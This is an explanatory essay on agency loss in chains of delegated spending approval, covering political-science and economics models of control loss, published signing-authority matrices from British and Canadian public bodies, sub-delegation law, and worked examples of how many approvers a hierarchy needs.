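# Agency Loss in Chains of Delegated Spending Approval

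## What are delegation chains and agency loss?

In a chain of delegation, one person gives authority to a second, who gives part of it to a third, and so on. Most large organisations control their spending this way. Shareholders or members choose a board, the board authorises a chief executive to spend money, and the chief executive authorises managers to approve smaller amounts. At every link, the result can differ from what the people at the top wanted. Political scientists and economists call that difference agency loss, and they have argued for decades about how large it gets and what principals (the people who delegate) can do about it.

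Suppose a data team at an insurance company, the requester, asks for $400,000 to rent extra computing power for a year. The request goes to the department head, then the division director, then the chief executive. All three are approvers, people who may grant or refuse a request at their level. How far up a request has to go usually depends on approval limits, the largest amounts that each role may approve alone. An agent decides or acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or a body. Most people in the chain are both. The director, for example, is the chief executive's agent and the department head's principal. The director got her power to approve spending from the chief executive, so when she lets the department head approve some of it, she is sub-delegating, which means handing on authority that was delegated to her. The board, which will probably never hear of the request,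 is the principal of the whole arrangement.

### From voters to civil servants

The standard description of such a chain comes from the study of parliaments. In 2000 the political scientist Kaare Strøm described parliamentary democracy as a chain of four links, in which voters delegate to members of parliament, members of parliament to a government, the government to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, one link at a time, from civil servants up to voters. A voter who dislikes how a tax office behaves cannot dismiss the official, but can vote against a member of parliament and hope the pressure passes down the other three links.

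Strøm took his definition of accountability from James Fearon. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012), a chapter first published in 1999, defines one person as accountable to another if there is an understanding that the first must act on behalf of the second, and the second has the power, under formal or informal rules, to reward or punish the first for how they do it. Fearon's examples include employees and employers, chief executives and boards, and boards and stockholders, so the definition readily applies to companies.

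The department head in the example formally meets both conditions, since he has a duty to the director and she can promote or remove him. But Fearon points out that the interesting questions come after the definition, starting with what the agent is accountable for. A department head might answer for staying within budget or for having checked each request properly, which are very different jobs. The director also cannot punish a bad approval she never finds out about.

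In parliaments, political parties are mainly what hold the chain of delegation together. According to Müller (2000), in *Political parties in parliamentary democracies*, parties structure elections and make and break governments, but their role generally weakens further down the chain. Most people consider it illegitimate for a party to steer civil servants at all. Parties therefore have much less control over a ministry clerk than over a member of parliament, so the clerk needs other controls.

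### Measuring the loss

In *Abdication or Delegation?*, an essay on the US Congress and its agencies, McCubbins distinguishes agency losses from agency costs. Agency losses arise when the agent's choices are worse, from the principal's point of view, than those the principal could have had. Agency costs are the money and time the principal spends on having an agent, including salaries and supervision. If three managers each spend an hour reading a request, that time is an agency cost, and for a small request it can easily exceed the loss it prevents.

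*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) offers a useful model of agency loss. A legislature (the principal) delegates the drafting of a policy to an expert (the agent). The expert makes a proposal, and the legislature, much like a spending approver, can only accept it or keep the existing policy. The result depends on whether the principal knows enough to tell if the proposal is better than the existing policy, and on whether the agent's best proposal is also the best one for the principal. If both are true, the principal gets exactly what it wanted. If only one is true, the principal may miss its ideal but ends up no worse off than under the existing policy. If neither is true, it may regret having delegated.

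Suppose the board would have spent $250,000 if it knew everything the data team knows. If the full $400,000 goes through, the agency loss is $150,000. The simplest version of the model assumes that overspending and underspending by the same amount are equally bad. Refusing the request would leave the company $250,000 below the ideal, which is worse than overspending by $150,000, so a perfectly informed approver who can only say yes or no should sign. By the same arithmetic, she should sign any request under $500,000. Her knowledge lets her block requests that are worse than spending nothing, but she should still approve many padded ones. Real approvers can usually send a request back and ask for a smaller figure, which helps if they have some idea what the right figure is.

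Agents often don't do what their principals want. Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of graduate students' notes on a 1991 book about how Congress delegates, lists three sources of this loss. The first is hidden information, which the agent has and the principal does not. The data team may know that half of its machines sit idle at weekends and leave this out of the request. The second is hidden action, which the principal cannot observe. The director sees the department head's signature, but not whether he spent an hour or ten seconds on the usage figures. That checking, as distinct from the signing, is scrutiny. The third is Madison's dilemma, which is that any power that lets an agent do the job can also be turned against the principal. A department head who can approve computing can approve computing that mainly makes his own department look important.

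### Four controls

The same notes describe four ways to contain agency loss, two of which a principal can use before handing over any authority. The first is contract design, which means choosing terms that make the agent want roughly what the principal wants. For example, the principal can charge computing to the team's own budget so that the team pays for any padding. The second is screening, which means picking agents who already share the principal's aims.

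The other two work once the agent has the authority. One is monitoring and reporting, such as a monthly statement of how much of the new capacity the team used. This takes time, and the team may well write the statement itself. The other is an institutional check, in which a second agent with different interests can block or report the first, such as a purchasing office with no stake in the team's projects. McCubbins gives the example of US workplace safety, where the original design required one agency to identify a hazard before a different agency could regulate it.

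*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two forms of monitoring, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the principal actively looks for problems, as when an internal auditor rechecks fifty randomly chosen approved requests every quarter. With a fire alarm, the principal waits until someone who has been harmed complains. Fire alarms require much less effort from the principal. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) points out that patrols also reduce the benefit of delegating, because a principal who rechecks everything saves no time by having an agent.

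Fire alarms are less likely to expose wrongly approved spending because clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when the official wrongly grants it. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) takes this point from work by the economist Canice Prendergast. The data team will protest if the director turns down its request, but nobody on the team will write to the chief executive to report an extra $150,000. An approver who hears complaints only about refusals has a good reason to approve. Other departments that wanted the same money could object to an approval, if they know about the request. But Cameron and Gordon describe a problem there too, from a study of dissenting judges. A dissenter whose views are too far from the higher court's raises the alarm too often, and the higher court may stop listening. A department that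 objects to every rival's request would probably be ignored too.

### Does delegating mean giving up control?

Many scholars have doubted that any of these controls does much. Max Weber argued that officials keep their knowledge secret and that elected bodies cannot match it, which makes delegation amount to abdication. McCubbins summarises two other mechanisms that later critics proposed. Theodore Lowi thought that a programme with its own specialised jurisdiction becomes a power structure that resists central direction, and Louis Fisher observed that oversight benefits the legislature as a whole, so no single member has much reason to do the work.

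Kiewiet and McCubbins (1991) give the opposing school's main statement in *The Logic of Delegation*. They argue that how well a principal delegates matters far more than how much it delegates. Their test case is a chain of spending requests. In 1921 Congress gave the president the exclusive right to propose the annual budget, and a new Budget Bureau later gained the power to clear agencies' requests, and even their testimony, before Congress received them. Those who see this as abdication think Congress let the executive decide what it would hear. Kiewiet and McCubbins reply, according to the Wikisum notes, that the Republican majority of 1921 wanted austerity and built the Bureau to get it. Agency heads could still appeal directly to a congressional subcommittee, Congress could order them to supply information, and the Bureau could clear officials' prepared statements but not their answers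 to questions.

Lupia and McCubbins think that both camps assumed what they needed to prove, and in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* they narrow the dispute to one condition. As long as the principal can still reward and punish, delegation amounts to abdication only when the agent has so much hidden knowledge that the principal cannot tell good actions from bad ones. She can avoid this without becoming an expert. She can learn from an informant if he shares her preferences, has to make a sacrifice she can observe, or faces a penalty for lying, or if someone might verify what he says.

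Even with a penalty for lying, the principal may learn only part of what she needs to know. In a worked example from *Who Controls?*, an informant gets $19 if the principal accepts proposal X, $24 if she accepts proposal Y and $11 if she rejects either. Lying costs him $10. Persuading her to accept a bad X would gain him only $8, so he tells the truth about it. Persuading her to accept a bad Y would gain him $13, so he lies. When he says that a proposal is good for her, she can therefore rule out a bad X but not a bad Y. The penalty also deters him less if it is uncertain. If he pays only when someone checks his story before she decides, and the chance of that is one in four, lying about X becomes worthwhile too, because he gains $8 three times in four and loses $10 one time in four.

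These results refute the claim that delegation always ends in abdication, which Lupia and McCubbins (2000) reject outright in *Representation or abdication?*, but they do not show that principals usually stay in control. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins concluded that members of the US Congress had considerable power over their agents, while most legislators in Britain and Japan had rather little. How much control principals keep depends on the institution, and in a company it depends on who has a reason to tell the board the truth.

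Judges still disagree on the same question. At the Supreme Court hearing on President Trump's tariffs, a case Trump lost, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked what would stop Congress from "just abdicating all responsibility" for foreign commerce (Root, 2026). In *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Amar (2026) endorses Gorsuch's worry that delegated power is hard to get back, since the president who received it can veto the bill that would take it away. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted in Lawfare, doubted that courts should obstruct a grant of power that the Constitution allows. Delegated power is much easier to get back in a company, where a board can normally withdraw a manager's authority without the manager's consent.

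*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) dealt with two layers of delegation at once. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone carriers for subsidies, and the Commission relied on a private company to project the costs. A lower court found the combination unconstitutional even if each layer was lawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with three justices dissenting, because the company only makes recommendations and the Commission makes the final decision. After the Commission publishes the resulting charge, it has 14 days to make changes before the charge counts as approved. The Supreme Court's ruling settles who may decide, but not how closely anyone at the Commission checks the figures each quarter.

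### Authority goes down, requests go up

The same separation exists in any approval chain, because authority passes down from the board to the department head while requests go up from the data team towards the board. McCubbins names three conditions that together produce agency loss: the agent can act without asking first, the agent's interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. A department head who approves spending within his own limit meets the first condition, but the data team does not, because it has to ask. Requests should therefore be safer than delegated authority, but that safety depends entirely on the approvers' scrutiny. If all three approvers sign whatever reaches them, the data team in effect meets the first condition too.

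A longer chain may therefore have different effects in each direction. Each extra level adds someone who can misread or bend what the board wanted on the way down, but who could also refuse a request on the way up. A fourth approver on the $400,000 request might misunderstand the board, but might also ask about the idle machines. Economists call the share of a superior's intentions lost between levels "control loss". Even on the way down, an extra level need not hurt. Vlaicu (2009) modelled an executive elected directly by voters and one appointed by an elected legislature, and found that the appointed executive can perform better despite the additional agency problem, especially when the issues are complex and the legislature is independent of the executive.

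## How does a signing-authority matrix work?

A signing-authority matrix is a table showing which roles may approve which kinds of commitment, and up to what amount. Many public bodies publish theirs, often as a "scheme of delegation". In the insurance company, the matrix would determine whether the data team's request stops at the department head or goes on to the chief executive.

### A matrix from the British health service

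NHS Blood and Transplant's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) is a fairly typical example. The organisation collects blood in England and runs organ donation across the UK. Each row of its matrix covers one category of decision, and the columns run from the government, through the board and the chief executive, down to more junior roles. The most important row covers projects, capital and commercial spending, and its limits for projects look like this:

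| Cost, excluding VAT | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to £50,000 | Assistant director |
| Up to £250,000 | Director |
| Up to £500,000 | Executive director |
| Up to £3 million | Investment Committee |
| Up to £10 million | Chief executive, once the Investment Committee has endorsed the request |
| Above £10 million | Board, with the health department deciding from £50 million (including VAT) |

Managers have to count the cost over the whole life of the asset or contract. A five-year contract at £15,000 a year therefore counts as £75,000, which is more than an assistant director can approve.

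The limits apply only to money already in the budget. For anything else, "delegation is zero", and even a small purchase has to go to the Investment Committee. The renumbering of the notes in the 2026–27 draft of NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of Financial Delegated Limits* suggests that the organisation planned to delete this rule, though other rules still require managers to stay within their budgets.

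The draft would also double the chief executive's ceiling to £20 million and raise the threshold for the health department's approval of supplier contracts to the same amount. Dominy and Boud (2026), in *Standing Orders, Scheme of Delegation and Standing Financial Instructions*, asked the board to approve it in May 2026. Under the draft, the chief executive alone could approve a £15 million contract that used to need the board and the department, which would remove two levels from the chain.

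Other rows have much lower limits, or none. According to the same draft, all new property leases and all advertising need the health department's approval, whatever they cost. Consultancy spending of £100,000 or more needs a minister's approval. A staff accountant may write off a bad debt of up to £50. The limits seem to depend as much on how sensitive the government considers a type of spending as on how large it is.

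Suppose the data team worked for the blood service and wanted £400,000 of computing on a one-year contract. The request would need approval from an executive director, the chief digital and information officer (because it is IT), an assistant director on the commercial side (because the money goes to a supplier) and the health department's digital team. Only one of the four is the team's own line management. The others are closer to the institutional checks described earlier, since they have different jobs and no particular stake in the project. If the contract had an option to extend for two more years, it would count as £1.2 million under the draft, and the Investment Committee would decide.

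Only the board may set the organisation's strategic aims, approve the five-year business plan and the annual budget, or open and close bank accounts. It may also decide any other matter it wishes. The chief executive may take back any power he or she has delegated to an officer.

Some rules send a request to a more senior approver for reasons other than its size. Officers at the blood service should not use their delegated powers on matters they judge likely to cause public concern. Glasgow Caledonian University's *Delegated Authority & Contracts Policy* (2024) requires staff to pass a decision to its executive group if it carries more risk than the university wants to take, even when the amount is within their limit. Both rules depend on the approver noticing the problem, so they don't work if the approver hasn't read the request.

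### Who approves and who only recommends

Several people may say yes to a request when only one of them can commit the money. Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post offices, defines the difference in its matrix, *Delegated Authorities*. "Approve" means final authorisation, while "approve for recommendation" means only that the request may go to the next stage. Operating spending above £5 million can go to an expenditure committee and then to the Strategic Executive Group, which can only recommend it, before the board approves it. Members of these two lower committees might reasonably ask whether the request is ready for the board, which is easier to answer than whether the company should spend the money.

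Finance officers often check requests without having any power to approve them. Under the *Scheme of Financial Delegation* of Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board in north Wales, the chief finance officer of each division may "review" and "ratify" a purchase but not approve it, which is the budget manager's job. The purchasing software therefore gives these officers a limit of £0. The amounts alone don't show their part in the process, which is mostly checking.

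The Welsh board also requires managers at each lower level to approve a purchase before it moves up. A purchase of £800,000 needs the chief executive's approval, but only after the managers below have signed, and any of them can stop the request. Royal Roads University's *Signing Authority* (2023), from Canada, instead lets the president approve any commitment in place of the usual signing officers. This is quicker, but the university loses the benefit of those officers' review.

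### May a delegate delegate?

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*), because whoever granted the power chose a particular person or body to use it. Fegan (2020) writes in *The Scope of and Limits to Central Government Powers* that in modern British law, only the public authority given a discretionary power may ordinarily exercise it, but different considerations apply to ministers.

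The Carltona principle is named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case. As the UK Supreme Court summarizes it, responsible officials in a department normally exercise the minister's powers under the minister's authority. Without a rule like this, a minister would have to sign everything personally.

The principle has limits. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, under an order that a junior minister had signed. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled the detention unlawful because the Secretary of State had not signed the order himself. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) explains that the judges considered potentially unlimited detention without trial a "momentous" power and saw no evidence that signing the orders would have overburdened the Secretary of State.

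The government thinks the court got this wrong. UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a ministerial statement, describes two clauses that would retrospectively treat such orders as the Secretary of State's own. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 19th May 2026* (2026) records the government still arguing that it needed the bill, partly to put beyond doubt that the Carltona principle had applied to these orders. A routine purchase is far less serious than internment, so a court would be unlikely to insist on the chief executive's own signature for it, whether or not the bill passes.

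When a statute doesn't mention sub-delegation, American courts presume that the head of an agency may pass a power to a subordinate but not to an outsider, such as a private company or another agency (Nou 2017, *Subdelegating Powers*). They reason that the agency head remains accountable for what subordinates do, and that outsiders are more likely to want something different. Nou has some doubts about this reasoning. The Office of Legal Counsel, for example, is part of the US Justice Department and uses the Attorney General's delegated authority, but people tend to see it as independent, and overruling it would probably cause an outcry.

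Nou also distinguishes final sub-delegation, where the superior gives up the right to overrule, from reviewable sub-delegation, where she keeps a veto. An approval limit combines the two, because the manager's decision is normally final below the limit and only advisory above it.

Nou argues that a superior may give up her veto, rather than keep it and never use it, because a subordinate has more reason to gather information if he knows that his decision will stand. The superior also saves the time she would spend reviewing his advice. Nou therefore expects final sub-delegation where the two want similar things and where review takes a lot of work, as with technical questions. The theory is plausible, but Nou had no large dataset to test it on, partly because agencies do not always publish their sub-delegations.

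Sub-delegation is common. The US Environmental Protection Agency once counted more than 500 sub-delegations. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, more than 376 rules let staff act for the commissioners. Luis Aguilar, a former commissioner whom Nou quotes, warned new colleagues that they might read about a "Commission action" in a newspaper and have no idea what it was.

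### Sub-delegation, absence and separation of duties

The matrix usually specifies whether an approver may sub-delegate. Royal Roads University's has a yes-or-no column for this, completed for each type of commitment. Vice-presidents may pass on the power to buy software or hire consultants, but not the power to borrow money, settle lawsuits or buy land. Any sub-delegation must be in writing, with a copy to the finance office. At the blood service, committees may not pass executive powers to sub-committees unless the board expressly allows it, but each director arranges delegation in their own area. The published table shows only the "first level" of delegation, so an outsider can't tell from it how long the chain is.

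Glasgow Caledonian University sets out four levels of delegation. The principal gives spending limits to members of the executive group, who give limits to deans and heads of department, who give limits to their staff, who may give limits to people working on particular projects. To save paperwork, a dean can fill in a single form for "All Project Account Holders" and "All" projects, with one limit for everyone. This puts the delegation in writing without requiring anyone to consider whether each person should have it.

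A person who delegates a task remains responsible for it. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's draft *Standing Financial Instructions* (2026), the chief executive and the chief financial officer delegate their detailed duties as far as possible but remain accountable for financial control. A breach of the instructions can lead to dismissal. Staff must report any breach, and it is reported to the audit committee at its next meeting.

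A signing-authority matrix also needs rules for when approvers are away. At the blood service, an absent officer's powers go to his or her superior, unless someone has formally arranged other cover and told the chief financial officer. At Royal Roads, the absent officer may choose a temporary replacement in writing. Passing the power upwards keeps it from more junior staff, but it can also remove a check. If a request needs signatures from both a manager and her superior, the superior may end up supplying both when the manager is away.

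Separation of duties means no one person controls a whole transaction. The person who asks for the money should not approve the request, and someone else should confirm that the goods arrived and make the payment. The blood service's chief financial officer must build this separation into its financial procedures. Its overseas travel rules follow the same idea. Executive directors approve their staff's trips, the chief executive approves the directors' trips, and the chair approves the chief executive's.

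A second signatory is not always independent of the first. At Glasgow Caledonian, a member of the executive group may approve the principal's expense claims below £1,000, even though the principal gives that member authority to spend. Larger claims go to the chair of the governing body or of its finance committee, who has much less reason to defer to the principal.

### One hundred requests for £9,000

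Suppose a university gives heads of department a limit of £10,000, deans £50,000 and members of its executive group £250,000, the limits Glasgow Caledonian uses. Over a year, heads of department approve one hundred requests for £9,000 each, including VAT. They have committed £900,000 without a dean seeing any of the requests, though a single request for that amount would have exceeded all three limits.

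This can happen without any cheating, since a hundred research groups might each need a £9,000 instrument. But a requester who wants to avoid needing the dean's approval can also divide one large purchase into parts that each stay under the limit, and real purchasing records do show clusters just below approval limits. Many organisations therefore ban this practice, called splitting. To enforce the ban, someone has to recognise that the parts belong together, and the ban doesn't apply if the hundred requests really are separate.

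Rules that add up related purchases are easier to apply, because nobody has to prove a motive. In the Welsh matrix, the limit for general spending applies to the single order, the annual value of orders or the total value of the contract, whichever is highest. If all hundred purchases came under one contract, they would count as £900,000 and go to the chief executive. With a hundred different suppliers, the result depends on which orders the finance staff add together, which the table doesn't define.

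Some other rules that add up spending would not catch the hundred requests. Royal Roads applies its limits to single transactions but adds any amendment to the value of the original contract. A manager with a $10,000 limit who signed a $9,000 contract could not double it by amendment, but could sign a second contract. The blood service's whole-life rule would count a five-year subscription at £9,000 a year as £45,000, but would not add together one hundred unrelated purchases.

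The blood service needs the health department's approval to hire an agency worker for six months or more. A manager might try to avoid this by using two five-month contracts with a short break between them, but the department treats them as one contract if the worker returns to the same role within three months.

An annual cap works even when the items have nothing in common. Glasgow Caledonian University has one for bad debts: the chief operating officer may write off up to £25,000 at a time but no more than £500,000 a year. If the hundred items were debts of £9,000, the 56th would take the total to £504,000 and need the principal's approval. Similarly, reorganisations need the governing body's approval if they create or remove more than 30 posts at once or more than 100 in a year. The university has no annual cap on ordinary purchases.

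For those, the main protection is the unit's budget. If all the requests came from one department with £300,000 to spend, the money would run out after 33 of them. If they came from ten departments with £100,000 each, every department would spend £90,000 and stay within its budget. The governing body would have agreed to the total when it approved the budgets, but not to the individual purchases. For chains of AI agents, some designers propose budgets that shrink at every hand-over, which would limit total spending in much the same way.

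Periodic reports might reveal the pattern, but only after the university had committed the money. The blood service's chief financial officer reports income and spending to every board meeting and has to explain any material difference from the plan. One hundred purchases of £9,000 over a year average £75,000 a month, which would stand out unless the budget already included it.

A purchasing office that signs every contract may have the best chance of noticing, because all hundred requests reach the same few people, whereas twenty heads of department would see only five each. But the purchasing staff would need to compare the requests, and signing a single contract doesn't require that.

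Most of the other rules would not help. Each request could fully comply with the rules on written sub-delegation, absence cover and separation of duties. The rule that higher approvals must rest on lower ones never applies, because there are no higher approvals. Reducing the first limit to £5,000 would send all hundred requests to the deans, at least until people started asking for £4,500 at a time to stay under the new limit.

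Sending the requests to a dean would not guarantee that anyone read them either. A matrix lists who may approve a request and the signatures show who approved it, but there is no record of how closely anyone examined it. Some procedures provide more information about review. Nou notes that when the Securities and Exchange Commission declines to review an initial decision by one of its administrative judges, it issues an order to that effect, so the parties know that the commissioners left the decision alone. A spending approval normally includes no statement about whether the approver reviewed the request. A dean who spent ten minutes on each of the hundred requests would need nearly 17 hours, and one who spent ten seconds on each would need about 17 minutes, but the finance system would show the same hundred approvals in both cases.

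## Does control weaken with every added level?

The usual argument that control weakens with every added level comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who wanted to explain why companies do not grow forever. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) defines control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. The rest, 1 − *a*, is the control loss at that link.

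Suppose *a* is the same at every link, and nobody further down recovers what an earlier link lost. Each subordinate then satisfies a fraction *a* of what is left of the original intentions, so *a*ⁿ survives after *n* links. The insurance company has four links, running from the board through the chief executive, the division director and the department head to the data team. If each subordinate satisfies 90% of what his or her superior wanted, about 66% of what the board wanted reaches the team (0.9⁴), and about a third is lost.

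Williamson gave two reasons for the loss, one of which is distortion. He relied on experiments by Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes reversed, though the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. When eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl became a recognisable cat.

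The other reason is limited attention. A chief executive who is already fully occupied must give up some detail about her existing divisions to take on a new one, so her instructions to each become vaguer. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that Williamson thought this would happen even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and that conflicting objectives would make it worse.

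To see how this limits the size of a firm, suppose every manager supervises *s* people, so that *n* links lead down to *s*ⁿ production workers. Under perfect control, each worker would bring in *m* dollars after materials and other non-wage costs. In Williamson's formula, the whole wage bill, including the managers, comes to a fixed amount *w* per production worker. Profit is then:

*s*ⁿ × (*m* × *a*ⁿ − *w*)

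Each added level multiplies the workforce by *s* but reduces what each worker contributes. If every manager supervises five people, *m* is $100,000, *w* is $60,000 and *a* is 0.9, profit peaks at about $3.5 million with four links and 625 workers. A fifth link would raise the workforce to 3,125, but each worker would contribute about $59,000, less than they cost. If *a* is 0.95 instead, the peak moves to nine links and nearly two million workers. The model implies a limit for any *a* below 1, but finding it would require measuring *a* very precisely, and a superior's intentions are hard to measure at all.

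### Can lost intentions come back?

The multiplication works only if later links don't restore what earlier ones lose. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption. If 10% of the top manager's instructions reach the next manager garbled, and 5% of the rest become garbled on the way to the worker, 85.5% arrive intact. They argue that it would be odd for a garbled instruction to correct itself further down.

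The argument that control weakens with every added level is convincing for instructions passed on by word of mouth. It is less convincing for a signing-authority matrix, which the board approves as a single document that anyone in the company can read. People can misread formal documents too, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out, but each of them misreads the original rather than a copy of a copy. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that organisations with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true, but a department head who is unsure what the board meant can sometimes ask the board.

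Adding a level also changes the other links. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn compare two ways of managing a hundred workers. If each manager supervises ten people, the firm needs three levels, connected by two links. If each supervises five, it needs four levels and three links, but managers have more time for each subordinate and may lose less at each link. Two links that each preserve 0.85 of the original intentions preserve 0.72 overall, while three links at 0.92 preserve 0.78. The longer chain would match the shorter one at about 0.90 per link. Williamson's exponent gives the effect of an extra link when the others stay the same, which is unlikely in a real reorganisation.

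Organisations can also try to reduce the loss. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* reports simulations of Williamson's model with 3 to 11 levels. If each link preserved 0.9 of the control passed to it, control would fall from 0.81 with three levels to 0.35 with eleven. The paper recommends mentoring for large organisations with low turnover, and dual hierarchies for small organisations or those with high turnover. Both presumably help by giving the superior's intentions a second route down.

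Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are more pessimistic than Williamson. They think every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if its staff are honest and nothing around it changes. In their simulation, a boss asks a worker for information, gives orders based on the answer, and bases her next question on what she now believes. Random errors slightly distort each message. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control stayed high for a while and then suddenly collapsed. The other two runs also deteriorated when the simulation continued for longer.

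The mechanism is plausible, since a director who has stopped hearing about idle machines will probably stop asking about them. But in an earlier version of the simulation, where the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, control varied but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought this was unrealistic, so they added an exponent of 1.2, which makes poor questions produce disproportionately poor answers. The collapse depends heavily on the exponent, and they acknowledge that the model does not prove anything.

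### Do people know when someone is watching?

Williamson's basic model treats *a* as a fixed number. But a department head decides how hard to work, partly based on whether anyone might check. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, included this decision in their model. They found that the number of levels does not limit the size of the firm if employees cannot tell when their superiors are monitoring them, but that loss of control may limit it if they can.

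Suppose reading a request properly takes a department head $20 worth of effort, and the director has time to check one approval in ten. If he knows which one she will check, he can read that one and sign the other nine unread. If he doesn't know, and would lose a $300 bonus if she caught him, each unread request carries an expected penalty of $30, so he is better off reading them all. The director does the same amount of checking in both cases. Her own superior can check her in the same way, so effort does not have to decline from one level to the next.

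Economists dispute how far this result holds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say it needs "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, review the same literature and mention no refutation. They report that Qian, in a 1994 model where managers both monitor and produce, also found that loss of control cannot stop a firm from growing. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, a firm may or may not have a maximum size, depending on which reasonable parameter values are used.

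So there is no agreement that hierarchies must have a maximum size. In an approval chain, *a* depends partly on how the principal supervises, which she can change without removing any levels.

### Which instructions survive?

Some kinds of control pass down a hierarchy much better than others. Researchers collected 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and compared behaviour control (supervising how people do their work) with output control (measuring their results). Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels. Managers whose own superiors supervised them closely did not reliably supervise their staff the same way.

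Some of that inconsistency may have been sensible. In the analysis, behaviour control appeared to depend on local conditions, and a manager with experienced staff may have good reason to supervise less closely than her boss does. The survey also measured whether levels resembled each other, not whether the people at the top got what they wanted. Still, the inconsistency is hard to reconcile with a single *a* that applies to everything a superior wants.

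Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes a company where the difference between checking prices and supervising work showed in the staffing. The purchasing department's 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, including some 150 managers. A purchasing agent asked three or four manufacturers for a price, and the agent's supervisor mostly had to check whether the choice kept costs down. Warehouse foremen had to watch people work, ask them why they did things a certain way, and sometimes tell them to do something else.

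Even in purchasing, the simple check sometimes failed. Ouchi notes that when only one or two manufacturers could make a part, the company had to evaluate the contract in more detail and supervise the agent more closely.

In the insurance company, "spend no more than $300,000 this year" is an output measure. The board can pass it to the department head without much loss, because everyone can compare spending with the same number. "Find out whether the existing machines are busy before you approve new ones" is an instruction about behaviour, and it may not reach anyone below the director. The company could easily end up with limits that everyone obeys and scrutiny that varies from one manager to the next. The data team's request is also closer to the part with one manufacturer, because the director can compare prices for computing power, but no supplier will tell her how much the team needs.

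### Each level can refuse

When requests travel up the chain, the same multiplication can help the board. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a hierarchy in which each level evaluates only the projects that the level below has approved, and a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. If each approver passes a bad request with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then *n* approvers pass a fraction *p*ⁿ of the bad requests.

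If each approver passes 30% of bad requests, three in a row pass 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But approvers also reject good requests. If each passes 90% of those, only 73% get through all three.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what people ask for. Suppose the company receives 100 requests a year, reviews cost nothing, and approving a good request gains the company $100,000 while approving a bad one loses the same amount.

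| Approvers | Bad requests passed | Good requests passed | Net gain if half are good | Net gain if a quarter are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | $3.00m | $0 |
| 2 | 9% | 81% | $3.60m | $1.35m |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% | $3.51m | $1.62m |
| 4 | 0.8% | 66% | $3.24m | $1.58m |

If half the requests are good, the company should have two approvers. If only a quarter are good, it should have three. If 90 of the 100 are good, it would do better with no approvers, because approving everything would gain $8 million, while a single approver would stop seven of the ten bad requests but also nine good ones, reducing the gain to $7.8 million.

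Sah and Stiglitz derived a formula for the best number of levels:

*n* = ln(*β* × ln *p*₂ / ln *p*₁) / ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the chance that an approver passes a good request, and *p*₂ is the chance that he passes a bad one. If reviews are free, *β* is the total the company would lose from all the bad requests divided by the total it would gain from all the good ones. In the table, *β* is 1 when half the requests are good and 3 when a quarter are, so the best number of levels is 2.2 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Costly reviews lower *β* and therefore the best number of levels.

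Higher approvers read fewer requests because the lower ones have already refused some. If half of the 100 requests are good, the second approver sees 60 and the third sees 45, for a total of 205 reviews, compared with 300 for a committee in which all three members read everything. But committee members can all read at once, while each level of a hierarchy has to wait for the one below it. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this delay can be costly, for instance when a competitor is racing for the same patent.

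A company can also add reviewers without giving each one a veto. A committee of three that approves whatever two members support would pass 97% of good requests and 22% of bad ones. When half the requests are good, it would gain the company $3.78 million, more than any hierarchy in the table. When only a quarter are good, it would gain $0.81 million, half as much as three successive approvers. Sah and Stiglitz conclude more generally that an organisation should require more agreement when proposals are worse.

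They also considered what they call a polyarchy, where a project goes ahead as soon as any one member accepts it. Three approvers, each with a miss rate of 0.3, would pass 66% of bad requests this way, compared with 2.7% in the hierarchy. A company can create this arrangement by accident if it lets a requester take a refused request to another manager with authority to approve it.

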